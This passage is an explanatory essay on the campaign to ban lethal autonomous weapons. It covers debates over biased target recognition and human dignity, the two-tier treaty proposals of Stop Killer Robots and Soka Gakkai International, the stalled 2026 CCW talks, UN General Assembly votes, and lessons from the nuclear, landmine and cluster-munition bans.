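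But companies can fix a fault more easily when they have photographs for which the correct answers are known. On a battlefield, no one may ever establish whether a dead person was a fighter, and Human Rights Watch notes that collecting more data could mean more surveillance of marginalised people. The overall error rate can also fall without changing each group's share of the errors. If both rates in the invented example fell by 90%, Group B would still suffer 91% of the false matches, though there would be far fewer victims.

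The roboticist Ronald Arkin makes a more ambitious defence, arguing in work including *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Plight of the Non-Combatant* (2013) that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot need not fear for its life, so it could hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot, and it would not seek revenge. He does not claim that existing weapons meet this standard. The CSIS report offers some support for a narrower version of his view, saying that automated recognition reduces the effects of fatigue, stress and uneven skill.

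Human Rights Watch accepts that soldiers and police commit abuses, sometimes terrible ones, but replies that people can learn to correct their biases and can be punished, whereas machines cannot. Chengeta's evidence makes the point about punishment less convincing. In the text published by Chatham House, he cites a UN committee's concern that officials responsible for racist violence often escape proper accountability. If so, human accountability also often fails victims, though Chengeta and Ramsay-Jones both expect machines to make this worse. To settle the matter, researchers would need to compare the mistakes soldiers and machines make in similar situations and how these affect different groups. No such comparison appears to be public.

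Software does have one clear advantage over soldiers, which is that testers can show it thousands of cases and change only a person's skin colour or sex. *Gender Shades* was itself an audit, and better products followed. But armies have reasons to keep their target profiles and test results secret. In Zaporizhzhia, outsiders could inspect the drone's code only because Ukrainians obtained its computer and it was not encrypted.

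Auditing an autonomous weapon before use may not settle who is responsible for what it does afterwards, either. Some lawyers argue that existing law already makes those who deploy such a weapon responsible for its effects. Castellanos-Jankiewicz replies that criminal law usually requires intent connected to a particular attack, and that no one may be able to verify what a drone's sensors detected after jamming cut its communications. An army could make verification easier by recording the sensor data, if it recovered the recording and let independent investigators see it.

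### Would an unbiased weapon be acceptable?

An objection based only on bias would not rule out a weapon that made equally few mistakes about every group, but most opponents of autonomous weapons would still reject one. Human Rights Watch says its objection from human dignity would remain even if the weapons "could feasibly make no errors in outcomes". It objects to how the killing happens, because a machine cannot understand the value of a life or feel compassion, and treats its target as a set of data points. This argument applies the coalition's idea of digital dehumanisation to killing.

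Someone could object that an artillery shell does not understand the value of a life either, and that gunners often never see the people they kill. With artillery, though, a person still decides to make each particular attack. Whether that decision protects the victim's dignity is a moral question, and a follower of Arkin might think dignity matters less than the number of civilians who survive.

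The Zaporizhzhia strike shows another limit. If the reports are right, the drone was looking for propane tanks and did not classify the victims as anything. The lack of human control explains their deaths better than a biased target profile or the reduction of people to data, since no operator could call off the attack when people were nearby.

People who accept the objection from dignity do not need the evidence of bias to justify banning weapons that target people. That evidence still matters to those who judge weapons by their results, because a weapon could reduce total civilian deaths while increasing the danger to one group. The evidence also applies to systems that only recommend targets.

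Ramsay-Jones's concern about unequal power would apply even if the software were unbiased. When officials describe attacks on civilians as accidental, Chengeta asks, "accidental attack on which civilian population?" He expects people of colour and civilians in the Muslim world to suffer most when states use autonomous weapons for policing and counterterrorism. The first reported deaths do not test that prediction because they occurred in a conventional war between Russia and Ukraine.

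## What treaty does she want, and what do faith and nuclear disarmament add to the case?

Stop Killer Robots and SGI want a treaty that would ban the use of autonomous weapons against people, however accurate or fair the software became. Ramsay-Jones has written mostly about the reasons for a ban, while the detailed proposals come from the two organisations and their allies.

### The three parts of the treaty

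At the UN in May 2025, Stop Killer Robots asked governments to ban systems that target people or that nobody can properly control, and to ensure meaningful human control over all other weapons. Diplomats call this mix of bans and rules a "two-tier approach", and Soka Gakkai International (SGI) supports it. Its representative at the 2024 Vienna conference called for a treaty to prohibit and regulate autonomy in weapons, according to SGI's *SGI at 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024). In July 2026, SGI said the treaty should include a ban on anti-personnel systems.

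A drone that fires on any warm, upright shape would fall under the ban on targeting people. The ban on uncontrollable systems might cover a weapon that kept learning after launch, because its user could not predict what it would attack. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles could remain legal, within limits.

Those limits matter as much as the bans. The Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia was apparently looking for propane tanks, so a ban on targeting people would not have covered it. But in March 2025 delegates were discussing a draft rule that would have restricted autonomous weapons to objects that are "military objectives by nature". That category includes battle tanks but not petrol stations, which become lawful targets only if an army uses them in certain ways. Stop Killer Robots (2025) welcomed the draft rule but urged states to write explicit rules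 on anti-personnel systems as well. A government could dispute an implied ban on targeting people more easily than a stated one.

### Human control in one attack

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also wants new law. Its paper *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) stresses that users will probably know little about whom these weapons will strike. Rules on human control are meant to reduce that uncertainty.

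Suppose an army wants to use an autonomous drone against tanks on a road near a village. Before launching it, the commander would need to know what the software recognises as a tank and what it tends to mistake for one, such as a combine harvester. The commander would check recent images for civilian traffic, then limit the drone to two kilometres of road, twenty minutes and one strike. An operator would watch the camera feed and call off the attack if a bus stopped beside the tank. If jamming cut the connection, the drone would have to abandon the attack. The army would keep the sensor recordings, and the commander would be accountable for the result.

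If the same drone searched a whole district for six hours, the commander would approve little more than a description of a target. The scene could change completely between launch and attack.

Governments disagree about how much of this is necessary. Some might accept careful planning without live supervision, especially since one reason armies want autonomy is to keep drones working when an enemy jams their signals. The wording of the CCW draft reflects the dispute. Human Rights Watch (2026) recommended attaching "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Otherwise, a government might argue that a person's judgment at the planning stage was enough and leave control of the attack to software.

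### A ban or a fairness rule?

Ramsay-Jones's intersectional approach would affect which situations the treaty covered. The CCW regulates weapons in armed conflict, but she is also concerned about policing and borders. Human Rights Watch welcomed the draft's reference to "applicable international law, in particular IHL" (international humanitarian law) because the phrase also covers human rights law. This matters to her case because human rights law prohibits racial discrimination, though the wording would not by itself extend a CCW protocol to the police.

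Her approach would also change how states tested the weapons that remained legal. Testers would have to compare groups such as Black women and white men, not just races and sexes separately. They would also have to consult the people most likely to suffer from mistakes. These requirements follow from her argument, though she has not set them out as treaty articles.

A treaty could instead allow unbiased weapons to target people. States would then have to agree on a measure of fairness, an acceptable difference between groups and a way to inspect secret software. Even a clear rule, such as requiring equal rates of mistaken attack, could lead to more deaths. If a weapon wrongly attacked one in 1,000 civilians from one group and two in 1,000 from another, its maker could comply by letting the first rate rise to two in 1,000 instead of lowering the second.

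A ban on targeting people avoids this problem because no level of accuracy would make such a weapon legal. It also fits Ramsay-Jones's argument about unequal power, which does not depend on biased software. But the ban would not remove bias from software that only recommends targets to a person, or stop a drone from attacking a type of vehicle that civilians in one region happen to drive. It would also be hard to enforce, because an army might convert an anti-vehicle drone into an anti-personnel one by changing its software.

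Governments have taken up the bias concern mainly in its weaker form. By September 2026 the CCW draft included references to preventing and mitigating bias, which Human Rights Watch urged states to keep. Mitigating bias means reducing it, which presupposes that the weapon may be used, so the references don't show that states accept Ramsay-Jones's conclusion.

### The Geneva talks

In 2023 the members of the CCW told a group of government experts to draft "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Netherlands chaired the group and produced a "rolling text", which it revised after each round of talks. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states took that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

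The experts agreed a final text in early September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Nicole van Rooijen, the executive director of Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text. The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, was to make the next decision. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) urged states to use the conference to launch treaty negotiations.

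Seven countries formally proposed this: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That would have been enough under majority voting, but the CCW's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains.

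Russia blocked the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, and delegates spent the week in informal meetings. The proposal then shrank, as Løvold (2026) describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate" |
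| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" disappears |

States finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They did not decide whether it would be binding or what it would contain.

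Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors. But his account agrees on the main points with that of Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, quotes Rauf as saying that "prohibitions and restrictions" disappeared at Russia's insistence. The American role in the final hours is less clear. Løvold says both Russia and the United States weakened the text during the week, but the specific objections he reports from the last night are Russian.

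Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. The result keeps Russia and the United States in the discussion, but the loss of "prohibitions" is serious for Ramsay-Jones's cause. Existing law allows soldiers to attack enemy fighters, so a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be a new rule. An instrument that only clarified existing law could require more human control without banning those weapons.

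### The General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, and support there has been much broader than the Geneva result suggests. On 2 December 2024, 166 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, three voted against and 15 abstained, as Human Rights Watch (2024) reports. The resolution created a new UN forum for discussion. In November 2025, the Assembly's disarmament committee backed another resolution by 156 votes to five, with eight abstentions. The next resolution, in October 2026, had the support of 163 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

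A vote for a resolution commits a government to far less than a treaty would, but the Assembly could start treaty negotiations by majority vote, and Russia would have no veto. A group of willing states could also negotiate outside the UN. After the committee vote in 2025, Stop Killer Robots asked for negotiations "with all those who are willing". Rauf thinks the states most committed to binding rules are increasingly ready to leave the CCW if it remains blocked, but he thinks their decision depends on progress there in 2027 and 2028. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted states to launch treaty negotiations in 2026, but by late November they had not done so and he was about to leave office.

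### The dignity of life

Soka Gakkai International (SGI) bases its religious case on the Nichiren Buddhist belief that every person can attain Buddhahood, the state of wisdom and compassion that the Buddha reached. In this view, that potential gives each life a worth that does not vary with race, nationality or behaviour, so the case does not depend on evidence about software. In a submission to the UN on military AI, SGI described its work as guided by Buddhist principles and asked governments to consider the technology from the standpoint of human dignity.

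A belief in the dignity of every life is a reason to protect even an enemy soldier whom a weapon has identified correctly. Evidence of racial bias gives little reason to do so. The belief therefore helps explain why SGI wants a complete ban on targeting people.

A critic might reply that respect for every life counts against all killing, not autonomous weapons in particular. Soka Gakkai International (SGI) gives a more specific reason in its statement of 23 July 2026, *Autonomous Weapons Systems*. It warns that if current trends in warfare continue, the threshold for using force will fall significantly and more people may die. This is a prediction about how governments will behave, which someone could accept or reject without any religious belief.

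SGI's Global Perspectives Committee issued the statement, building on the peace proposals of Daisaku Ikeda (World Tribune, 2026). Ikeda led SGI from its foundation in 1975 until his death in 2023. The committee also cited an encyclical (a formal letter on Catholic doctrine) by Pope Leo XIV, according to the Toda Peace Institute's *SGI Issues Statement on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026).

Faith groups were already cooperating in February 2021, when SGI, the World Council of Churches and Pax Christi Northern California, a Catholic peace group, issued "A Plea for Preserving Our Shared Humanity" to mark the International Day of Human Fraternity. Ekklesia (2021) reports that they called for an "urgent and firm rejection" of fully autonomous weapons and based this on the "inalienable dignity of the human person". Like Ramsay-Jones, they mentioned policing as well as armed conflict, but they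 argued mainly from what all people share, while she argues mainly from the unequal risks people face.

Religious groups give the campaign another way to reach governments and the public. The World Council of Churches alone has more than 300 member churches. But a statement by its leaders does not show that most people in those churches agree or would make the issue a priority.

### The nuclear precedent

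SGI's disarmament work began with nuclear weapons. On 8 September 1957 Josei Toda, the second president of the Soka Gakkai, condemned them before about 50,000 young members in Yokohama. He said he wanted to tear out the claws hidden in the depths of such weapons, and that anyone who used them, whatever their country, deserved death. SGI interprets this as an attack on the thinking that lets people justify mass killing for the sake of their own side, not as support for execution. Ramsay-Jones similarly traces harmful technology to the habit of ranking some lives below others.

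Soka Gakkai International (SGI) has worked with the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) since 2007, and Ramsay-Jones read out an interfaith statement on nuclear disarmament in Geneva in 2018. SGI also teaches the public about nuclear and autonomous weapons together. Between 2022 and 2024 it supported an exhibition on digital dehumanisation and a documentary about Semipalatinsk, the Soviet nuclear test site in what is now Kazakhstan, according to its *Report on Disarmament Education Activities*.

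The campaign against nuclear weapons shows how states can get around a veto. The Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva forum that also works by consensus, had produced no treaty since 1996. In December 2016, a majority in the UN General Assembly voted to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons outside that forum. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the treaty, with one against and one abstention, and it took effect in January 2021. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize in part for its work on the treaty.

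Campaigners can also draw on the wording of the 2017 treaty. States recognised in the preamble that nuclear-weapon activities had harmed indigenous peoples disproportionately. They also agreed to help victims without discrimination, in ways that take account of age and gender. Ramsay-Jones's intersectional approach therefore has some precedent in disarmament law, and a treaty on autonomous weapons could include similar provisions.

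### Would a treaty work without the main military powers?

None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the 2017 treaty or given up its weapons. The treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, which campaigners also secured outside the CCW, have more members, but the United States and Russia belong to neither. In 2023 the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia. These examples suggest that a ban may fail to bind the states most likely to use a weapon, and may lose members when they feel threatened.

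Campaigners reply that a treaty can make a weapon disreputable, and so influence governments and companies that never agreed to it. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, although the United States had refused to join the ban. When the CCW review conference failed to agree on a treaty in 2021, Verity Coyle of Amnesty International called for a process outside the CCW that could repeat the "breakthrough" on landmines and cluster munitions, Amnesty International UK reported.

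They can also argue for acting early. In 1995 the CCW itself banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies relied on them, and both Russia and the United States eventually joined the ban. Activists say armies have used autonomous drones in only a few cases so far, so governments may still have a similar opportunity. But armies had other ways to do what blinding lasers did, while a drone that can attack despite jamming has an obvious military advantage, so the major powers are much less likely to join another early ban.

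A treaty without those powers could still restrict the countries that joined. If it covered law enforcement, it would prevent their police and border guards from using autonomous weapons against people, and it could stop their companies from selling such weapons abroad. Both measures would help the communities Ramsay-Jones is concerned about, but the treaty would not protect people from an attack by a state that had not joined.
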